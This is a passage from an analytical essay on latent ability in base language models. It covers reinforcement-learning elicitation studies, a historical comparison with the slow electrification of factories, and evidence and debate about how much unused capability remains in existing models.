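Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave the model up to 256 attempts at each practice problem, repeated this three times, and sorted the problems by how soon the first correct answer appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it could not solve within 256. After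 that, they applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this process three times, measuring the model again in each round.

Reinforcement learning supplemented with a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method clearly extended what the models could solve, but reinforcement learning can't account for the whole gain, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside. The teacher supplied only about 60 solutions over three rounds, which is too few to teach much mathematics directly. They may have worked by giving the model its first successes on problems where it would otherwise have received no useful signal.

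### How far the results reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero has 671 billion. DeepSeek found in its early attempts that small models benefited much less from reinforcement learning. A larger model may also have more skills to combine, so the results could change in either direction with scale.

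The training runs were also short. At 1,024 answers per step, the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues produced about 460,000 answers, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Some developers now put as much compute into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, and an experiment that adds a tiny amount of compute is a poor guide to what happens when reinforcement learning doubles the total.

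Familiar benchmarks also make it hard to tell reasoning from memory. AIME 2024 took place months before the release of Qwen2.5, so its problems and solutions may have been in the pretraining data. A base model that has partly memorized a solution will occasionally produce it in 1,000 attempts, and pass@k will count this as latent reasoning. Talwar and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were only weakly related to correctness or favored wrong answers. Such rewards can hardly teach mathematics, so they must bring out something already in the model, which could be memory or reasoning. Wang and colleagues' invented systems avoid this problem, although calculating with made-up symbols is very different from research mathematics or software engineering.

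The pass@k results show that some gains on mathematics exams are not new abilities. For small models and ordinary training, most of the gain on single attempts comes from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. However, the experiments with invented tasks show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base could do in any practical number of attempts.

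There is little public evidence about which effect dominates in frontier models. Testing this requires many answers from both the base model and the trained model, and OpenAI has not released the base models behind o1 and its successors. DeepSeek has released both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so outside researchers could at least test a large model from the first generation of reasoning systems.

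## Why did the gains come years after the technology they rest on?

If a base model could already solve many of the problems that reasoning training taught it to solve reliably, someone could perhaps have brought out that ability sooner. Researchers published the idea behind reasoning training in 2022, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September 2024. GPT-3 had existed for 20 months before InstructGPT became OpenAI's default model. Such delays are common in the history of technology, and economists explain many of them by the need for complementary innovation, a further invention or reorganisation that a technology requires before it yields much of its value.

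### Why an invention waits for others

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the microchip, is one that many industries can use but that each has to adapt for itself. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) models how such a technology spreads. The 1995 journal version describes most of these technologies as opening up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). A better motor makes it more profitable to redesign a factory, and redesigned factories make it more profitable to improve motors.

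Each side therefore depends on work that the other side pays for. Suppose redesigning a factory costs $6 million and creates $10 million of value, but half of that value goes to the motor maker and the power company through higher sales. The factory's owner would spend $6 million to gain $5 million, so the redesign doesn't happen. A single owner of all three businesses would go ahead, because they would gain the full $10 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both innovate "too little, too late". Progress also slows when neither side can predict what the other will develop.

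### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

The best-known example is the electric motor, which took about 40 years to transform manufacturing. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it as a precedent when he asked why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of innovation in microelectronics and communications.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change from the point of view of the engineers who made it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and friction in them used up a third to three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, production stopped throughout the building.

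Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. By 1889, electric motors in American manufacturing had a capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.3% of the total capacity for driving machinery.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let a mill use cheap water power from a distant river, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

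From the 1890s, some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A department could stop its motor when it had no work, which typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

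The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. Since no shaft had to reach the machines, a manufacturer could arrange them in the order the work was done. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, with skylights and overhead cranes. David and Wright add that factories could spread out on a single floor. By 1901, manufacturers were reporting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

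Unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. The table combines Devine's figures on electrification with the productivity indexes he reproduces for American manufacturing (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
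| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the 20 years to 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose by about 50 points and output per hour rose by 28%. In the next ten years, the share rose by 25 points, but output per hour rose by 72%. Productivity evidently depended more on how factories used electricity than on how much they used.

### Why factories took 40 years

Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive long before most factories adopted it. By 1904, most observers expected it to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. But a firm with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so unit drive spread mainly through new buildings. The machines also had to change, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described motors built into machine tools as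 a trend.

Cheap power also came late. The share of manufacturers' motor capacity that ran on electricity bought from utilities rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919, after the utilities' steam turbines had made power much cheaper. Some utilities also supplied the missing expertise. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and engineer and install them for free.

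*The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, adds that early conversions could make the productivity statistics worse, because a factory that added motors while keeping its old belts and engines had more capital but hardly any more output. It also says that architects and engineers had to learn the new designs site by site, and that their know-how leaked to competitors, which weakened the incentive to acquire it.

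The 1920s boom had other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and David and Wright report that industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50 to 70% above their level of ten years earlier. Expensive labour gave firms a reason to reorganise, and Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. Growth in manufacturing output relative to labour and capital rose from under 1% a year to more than 5%. According to the summary of David's paper, only about half of this acceleration was statistically associated with electric motors.

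Britain started its national power grid much later, but its factories had caught up with American ones in the use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of a follower, which can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. DeepSeek had a similar advantage when it released R1 four months after o1-preview.

### Containers and the productivity J-curve

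The shipping container needed even less new science than unit drive. In April 1956, the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck-sized metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. A box saves little if dockers have to unpack it at the port, so the full gain required special cranes, ships built to hold containers, large yards beside the water, and trucks and trains that could carry the same box. The different owners of this equipment had to agree on a size, and dockers' unions had to accept far fewer jobs. The container hardly changed over the next twelve years, but regular container services across the Atlantic began only in 1966, and the International Organization for Standardization published its standard sizes in 1968.

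Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology starts a cycle in which output and productivity grow slowly or decline while firms invest in complementary inputs, then grow faster once enough of these are available. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) examined the conflict between high expectations of AI and disappointing statistics. They call the dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph, and attribute part of it to how statisticians count investment.

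Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes, so output falls to 90 and productivity appears to drop by 10%, because the accounts don't record the valuable redesign work as an investment. A year later all 100 workers are back on production and make 115 units. Productivity appears to rise by 28%, although output is only 15% higher than at the start, and part of that increase is the return on the uncounted year of redesign work.

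The capital figures in the table above fall until 1919 and then recover, which looks like a J-curve, but electricity can't have caused most of the fall. The index had already dropped from 100 to 78 by 1889, when electric motors supplied about 0.3% of factory power. Late nineteenth-century manufacturers were installing more machinery of every kind.

### How long did the AI techniques wait?

Instruction tuning and reasoning training are complementary innovations, like unit drive, because a base model is of little use to most people without them. The table shows when each technique and a sufficiently strong base model existed, and when the combination became a product.

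| Technique | First shown | Base model known to be strong enough | Product | Wait once both existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for following requests | 2017 on simulated robots and games, 2019 on GPT-2 | GPT-3, May 2020 | InstructGPT as default, January 2022 | 20 months |
| The same method for conversation | InstructGPT, January 2022 | GPT-3.5 base, on sale in March 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months |
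| Written reasoning steps | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | code-davinci-002, March 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months |
| Reasoning training | STaR, March 2022 | code-davinci-002 for school mathematics, Qwen2-Math-7B (August 2024) for AIME | o1-preview, September 2024 | 1 to 30 months |

The third column is the least certain, because it lists models on which the technique is known to have worked or had correct answers to build on, and weaker models might have been enough. RLHF made even a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 helpful, and the largest GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. The true date for AIME is probably well before August 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI has not published what reasoning training would have done for it.

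The product dates are also debatable. OpenAI let some customers try instruction-tuned models from January 2021, only eight months after GPT-3's release. Anyone with API access could use chain-of-thought prompting as soon as they read about it, and ChatGPT often wrote out its steps on mathematics problems without being asked. In 2024, o1-preview added training to reason at length before answering.

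### Missing techniques, weak models or no serious attempt?

OpenAI already had most of the techniques behind InstructGPT in 2019, when it used RLHF on GPT-2 for narrower tasks such as summarising and continuing a text in a given style. The wait was mostly for demonstrations and rankings that covered the wide range of requests customers actually made. Contractors needed time to produce these, but the work required no new mathematics.

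The basic algorithm for reasoning training also already existed. PPO, which came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison, dates from 2017, and STaR dates from 2022. But a published idea still has to be turned into a working method. DeepSeek had to discover that it could skip human demonstrations and that checking final answers with a program worked better at scale than having a trained model judge each step. Manufacturers in 1895 similarly had good motors but no machine tools or buildings designed around them.

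Weak base models are a better explanation for reasoning. STaR failed with GPT-2, chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models, and DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning achieved little on small ones. (FLAN's instruction tuning also failed to help smaller models on unfamiliar tasks.)

Pretraining research offers indirect support. Josephson and his colleagues tested three improvements that help at any scale on a model with 165 million parameters, and found that the combination was equivalent to about 3.5 times as much compute. Improvements that help only in large models, above all the Transformer, have been equivalent to 10 to 50 times as much. Researchers with small budgets could easily have overlooked such techniques. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or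 hundreds of advanced chips. His study leaves out post-training, so it can show only that this kind of delay is possible.

A model strong enough for some reasoning training existed by March 2022. With worked steps in its prompt, code-davinci-002 could solve most GSM8K problems. Training on such problems would have produced plenty of correct solutions to reinforce, and later rounds could have used harder problems. The resulting model might not have matched o1, since chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improves a model less when it has had less pretraining. But those gains shrank gradually, which suggests there was no date before which the method was useless.

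The remaining possibility is that nobody had seriously tried. This fits ChatGPT best, because OpenAI had the base model and the tuning method for more than eight months and shelved the chatbot for part of that time. For reasoning, a large company could easily afford a single run like R1-Zero's, which cost about $202,000. Finding out what to run cost more, and a team that saw no gain on a 7-billion-parameter model had good reason to stop.

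Developers also had a dependable alternative in pretraining, because scaling laws let them estimate what a larger run would achieve. In 2022, nobody could make a similar estimate for a large investment in reinforcement learning. A manufacturer in 1895 faced a similar choice between a steam engine with known costs and an electric motor expected to save less than 1%. Reasoning training probably remained small for so long because pretraining was the more predictable investment, although the companies' internal decisions are not public.

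Each explanation fits a different delay. InstructGPT mostly had to wait for human data on general requests, and ChatGPT had to wait for somebody to release the model to the public. o1 needed both a stronger base model than GPT-3 and a willingness to spend on an uncertain method.

### Where the comparison with electricity fails

Electrification looked gradual partly because factories converted one at a time. Suppose each conversion raises a factory's output by 25%, and equal numbers of factories convert every year for 20 years. Each owner sees a sudden jump, but national output rises by only 1.25% of its original level each year. If all the factories converted on the same night, national output would rise by 25% at once.

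When OpenAI replaces the model behind its API or chat page, every customer gets the improved version that day. The kind of complementary innovation that spread slowly in 1920 can therefore cause a sudden rise in what AI users can do, even if the base model had made that rise possible long before.

The waits were also much shorter, from a month to two and a half years, compared with about 40 years for electricity. A developer can tune a model without demolishing anything and can keep the original weights in case the tuning fails. A run can also be quick, as with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took 198 hours. A manufacturer might have waited decades for a building to wear out before trying a new layout.

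OpenAI trains base models, tunes them and sells the result, so it keeps much of the benefit that a maker of electric motors would have shared with its customers. By Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's reasoning, this should bring complementary innovations sooner. OpenAI still did not launch ChatGPT quickly, because owning both the base model and the tuning removes the conflict over who pays but doesn't help a company recognise what its models can do. Factory owners, by contrast, often knew what electricity could do and had good reasons to wait.

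The comparison also supports the late-use reading less than it first appears to, because manufacturers in the 1920s had better motors than those of 1882. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and simpler, went on sale in 1892, and power became much cheaper after that. Redesigned factories and better electrical equipment arrived together, so the history can't show how much an early motor could have achieved in a redesigned factory.

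Base models also improved during the AI delays. GPT-4o was a much stronger starting point for reasoning training than GPT-3 would have been. With AI, however, researchers can test how much the later technique contributes by itself by applying it to an old model whose weights have not changed. LIMA and URIAL came close to such a test for instruction following by making good assistants out of existing base models with very little tuning or none.

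### How people use the comparison today

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that better methods and benchmark scores come well before widespread use, because organisations change slowly and dangerous applications need safety checks. They see AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet, which can still have very large effects, rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The essay relies heavily on the 40-year delay in electrification, according to a summary of it. In slides on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

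Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long organizations take to adopt AI, which is a different delay from the one between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A developer tunes its model once for everybody, but each hospital or law firm then has to decide which work to hand over, who checks it and who is liable for mistakes. Adoption does resemble the conversion of factories, and model developers control it much less than they control tuning. Models can therefore improve quickly and suddenly while adoption remains slow. Such improvements are little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, and slow adoption doesn't help much in predicting what the next model will be like.

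OpenAI now draws on the same history to argue for urgency. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), an OpenAI report addressed to governments, says that the largest gains from technologies such as steam engines and semiconductors came from widespread everyday use. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo writes that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that the company has to turn capability into usefulness through better products.

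This overhang covers abilities that a finished product shows to anyone who asks, whereas latent capability stays hidden in ordinary use. To support its claim, OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user. That figure measures computation rather than value, and power users are presumably defined by heavy use, so some gap follows from the definition. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the computation that would close the gap.

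History can't show how quickly the remaining gap will close. Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the eras of electricity and information technology were similar and expected growth to pick up, while the economist Robert Gordon thought information technology didn't measure up to electricity. David and Wright, who did much to popularise the comparison, warned against using it to predict the path of computers, because that path depended on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made. The delay could even be longer for information technology, according to the summary of David's 1990 paper, because factory buildings eventually wear out and force their owners to rebuild, while a firm's established ways of handling information can last indefinitely.

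## Is there still much unused ability in base models?

Instruction tuning and reasoning training both used abilities that base models had already had for months or years. If a lot of unused ability remains, a new technique could produce another sharp gain in existing models. If developers have already used most of it, large gains will depend on more pretraining or on post-training that teaches models new abilities.

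### A stock that pretraining fills

Unused ability behaves like a stock. Let P be the best score that anyone could get from a base model with a reasonable amount of prompting, software and post-training, and let U be the score that users get today. The stock is

S = P − U

A better base model raises P, and better post-training raises U. Suppose P is 80 and U is 20, and each new technique captures half of what remains. The first technique adds 30 points, the second 15 and the third 7.5, which brings U to 72.5 and leaves a stock of 7.5. If the developer then switches to a new base model with a P of 90 and U is initially still 72.5, the stock rises to 17.5. Post-training that teaches new abilities raises both P and U, so it may not shrink the stock at all.

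Nobody can measure P directly, because someone may always find a better technique. Pass@k gives a rough estimate, and by that measure the base models Yue and colleagues tested could do much more than they showed in a single attempt.

If the amount of unused ability in base models is shrinking, signs of this should also appear in published data. The best scores at a given level of pretraining compute would stop rising over time. Different ways of tuning the same base model would reach about the same score, and extra reinforcement learning on it would bring smaller and smaller gains.

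### The best scores at each level of compute

The broadest evidence on how the best scores change over time comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The researchers collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested some 2,400 more themselves, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. For each model, they estimated the compute C used to pretrain its base. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores:

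q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

where z is log₁₀ C, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. To make the curve follow the best models instead of the average ones, the fit penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it.

The researchers did not use the single best score because it depends on luck and on how many models people have tried. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause of this gap, but they note that when an improvement is broadly useful, several developers usually reproduce it.

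To see whether the limits had moved, they divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the limits had not moved, about 2% of the later models should have scored above the curve. The table shows the estimated limit for a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | Tests mainly | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
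|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 82.8% | Rose at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. Developers in early 2025 were therefore getting little more out of the same amount of pretraining than they had a year earlier. Untuned base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. By this measure, post-training mostly brought out ability in mathematics and following instructions, and little in knowledge.

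However, the stable limits may partly reflect how the leaderboard scores models. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, its software selects the offered answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes out any reasoning. o1 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by reasoning at length, and this scoring method would miss most of such a gain. The limits did move on the two benchmarks where models write out their answers.

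The 2,400 additional models date from April 2024 to March 2026, and many came out after the leaderboard closed. The old limits still held for nearly all of them, except on MATH Level 5, where the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of a rise for those with less.

We would expect this if large pretraining runs left much mathematical ability to bring out and small runs left little. This evidence doesn't prove the ability was already there, because a better-trained base model may also learn new mathematics more easily.

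### Why small models improved so much

The researchers also fitted the limit as a function of parameter count and date. The table shows their estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of the period.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Small models had nearly reached the maximum score on the mathematics test but were still far from it on the knowledge test, where larger models scored clearly higher. This is probably because a small network has less room to store facts, while a method for solving equations takes up little space.

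The rise from 3% to 94% may overstate how much unused ability small models had, because the later scores come from different base models than the earlier ones. Developers have been pretraining small models on more and more text. By the 6ND rule, a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens and about 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 13 trillion, so its pretraining compute rises more than sixfold while its size stays the same. Much of the improvement at a fixed size may therefore be ability added by more pretraining, which would also explain why the limit hardly rose at low compute.

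More text is probably only part of the explanation. The curve fitted to all periods together puts the limit on MATH Level 5 at only 54% for 10²⁴ FLOP, so a late 13-billion-parameter model must have benefited from something else too, such as reasoning training or better mathematical text in pretraining.

Some models may also have seen the test problems. The researchers tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 exam did better on it than their scores on another mathematics test, MATH-500, would predict, and found no statistically significant difference among 90 models. But MATH-500 was public before any of these models came out, so this check can't measure how much leaked MATH problems raised the scores.

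### Giving old and new base models the same tuning

A more direct way to look for unused ability is to give old base models the training that newer ones have had. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted

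score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the score from random guessing, c is the log compute at which models start to beat it, and α is how fast scores rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same pretraining compute.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, as multiple-choice tests. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

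| Benchmark | Before the shared tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models' lead over older ones almost disappeared after tuning because the older models gained much more, some rising from random guessing to well above chance. In another experiment, the researchers tuned only some of the older models. These outscored the untuned ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead newer models had held over older ones.

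The newer models did not seem to know more than older ones for the same compute, either. They were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions. Their lead on MMLU fell from 6.8 points to 0.8 when the software compared the probabilities of the written-out answers instead of asking the model to choose a letter.

This fits the stock model well, because the older base models had potential that didn't show in their scores and that depended mainly on pretraining compute. Better pretraining recipes had mostly raised U by moving some of the tuning into pretraining. Once older and newer models had the same tuning, the area by which the newer ones extended the frontier of best scores at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

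However, the models were trained for three passes over about 200 million tokens of mathematics data, close to a gigabyte of text. That is enough to teach a model a good deal, so the experiment shows what the older models could learn to do rather than what they could already do. It also covers only base models from before the first reasoning models.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, brought the test up to date with a method that needs almost no data. It has two stages:

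1. The model gets reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, which mostly teaches it the format.
2. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It answers each question many times, and training rewards whichever final answer is most common.

Wang and Heckel applied this two-stage training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had already trained to reason. In the originally reported scores, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. Scores were nearly the same when Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, which suggests that overfitting to the training questions doesn't explain the result.

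They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be an overstatement, since the base model caught up only after its own reinforcement learning. But the result does show that many training recipes bring one base model to roughly the same score, as we would expect if they all draw on the same limited ability already in the model. The versions that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning models' solutions kept an advantage, so learning from a stronger model could still add ability.

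*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, but gave out rewards at random. The checkpoint started at 20.5% on grade-school mathematics, and the best of 32 runs reached 78%. Only three runs gained more than ten points, and 15 collapsed to 5% or less, so this is impractical as a training method. But random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, and picking the best of 32 runs adds at most 5 bits, which is too little to teach arithmetic. The checkpoint must therefore have been able to do much more than its starting score suggested.

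Unused ability may be more common in fields where developers have done little training. Wang and Heckel also tested models on a hospital benchmark that requires diagnosing patients from their history, examinations and test results. After the two-stage training, models that had initially scored poorly reached accuracy comparable to that of human doctors.

### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning draws on a limited stock, its returns should flatten as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the average share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The results followed

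R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the score at the start of the curve. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In one set of runs, Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a B of about 2, which means the model has made 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. The estimated ceiling was 61%, and repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two points.

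Returns diminish, but the ceiling doesn't depend only on the base model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the fitted ceiling of an earlier recipe rose from 52% to 61%. The change corrected small differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them, which had been interfering with learning. It can't have added any mathematics to the base model. Allowing longer answers and training on more problems at a time also raised the ceiling.

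The first recipe leveled off at 52% because of the recipe itself, while the base model still had unused ability. A fitted ceiling is therefore only a lower limit on what a base model can do. But once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them mostly changed how quickly the model improved and left the ceiling about the same. This suggests that the final recipe got close to the most this model could gain from these problems.

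*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar S-shaped curve from a simplified model of training, and points out that the top of the fitted curve may not be the score that training would eventually reach. A curve that accurately predicts the score after the next doubling of compute can therefore still be wrong about the limit.

### The dispute over an overhang

In 2025, people working on AI safety debated whether models had a large "overhang" of abilities that nobody had brought out. The question matters because developers and regulators base their rules for dangerous abilities on test results. If a model can do much more than testers can bring out, it may already be past a limit that it appears to be well below.

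Those who believed base models had much unused ability pointed out that when GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do. They argued that later models should have hidden abilities too, because companies have since raced to build the next model instead of fully exploring the last one. Nobody can name these abilities, but that is weak evidence that they don't exist, because in 2022 hardly anyone could have said what reasoning training would achieve.

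Sceptics replied that reinforcement learning had since brought out most of the abilities that were easy to reach. In their experience, when a current model failed to find a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, the problem seemed to be a lack of understanding rather than a poor prompt. Improving the software around a model also tended to help less than waiting six months for a new model. Some of them still thought that models were performing below their potential on tasks such as operating a web browser or running a small shop, which developers had worked on far less than programming. As a cautious estimate, they suggested assuming that better training could make a model as good at such tasks as it already is at programming.

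The most useful question from the dispute was whether the best possible elicitation could make the top models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier match current ones. The answer depends on what counts as elicitation.

Prompts, software and repeated attempts alone could not draw out much unused ability, according to evidence from 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview only four months after GPT-4o, but voting among GPT-4o's answers still scored far below o1-preview on AIME. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since shown that changing the harness can close a very large gap on some tasks, but the standard harness there had been discarding the model's reasoning. One guess from the dispute is that using far more computation on each answer might give a model the equivalent of 6 to 12 months of progress, though at a price few users would pay.

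Base models may well still have much unused ability, if elicitation includes new post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI kept GPT-4o's base model through to GPT-5, a base model from the spring of 2024 was good enough for the best model of August 2025, and the scores of models built on it rose from 129 to 150 on Epoch AI's index without new pretraining. Even then, we can't tell from this example whether the base model already had the ability, because that much reinforcement learning may have taught it new things.

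The two sides were therefore partly talking about different kinds of unused ability. By mid-2025, prompts and software could probably bring out little more in programming and mathematics, where developers had trained models hardest, but further post-training could still improve the same base models a good deal.

### Does a new base model refill the stock?

Some people expect unused ability to shrink between large pretraining runs and grow again with each new base model. Khatri and colleagues' experiments support this. They applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to an 8-billion-parameter model and to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout's fitted performance ceiling was much higher, and it passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues' chess models likewise gained more from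 reinforcement learning when they had more pretraining. Neither experiment covers frontier models, and Khatri and colleagues leave the relationship between pretraining compute and the ceiling to future work.

Releases in 2026 are broadly consistent with this view. Cursor first did heavy reinforcement learning on one base model, then moved to pretraining a much larger one. That fits, although the company may simply have had more money to spend. The open models from before March 2026 fit better, because the limit on hard mathematics rose mainly for the models with the most pretraining compute.

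Other results from 2026 suggest that base models were not close to running out of unused ability. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points on a software benchmark during reinforcement learning alone. The best score on Epoch AI's index was also still rising at a steady rate in September 2026. If developers had been using up a fixed amount of unused ability, the rise should have begun to slow. It could have stayed steady because new base models kept adding unused ability, because the old ones still had plenty left, or because post-training was teaching new abilities. Without a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much of its lead came from a larger base model.

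Some pretraining text contains instruction data and reasoning models' output, so part of what a new base model can do comes from the post-training of earlier models. This also makes it harder to separate the ability that pretraining adds from the ability that post-training draws out.

An experiment with an old open model could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could apply the best post-training methods of 2026 to DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose weights have been public since December 2024, and compare the result with models that have had more pretraining. They would have to exclude solutions written by newer models, because training on those would add ability that didn't come from the base model. If the old model still performed much worse than the others once reinforcement learning had stopped improving it, the remaining gap would be a reasonable estimate of what newer pretraining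 had added.
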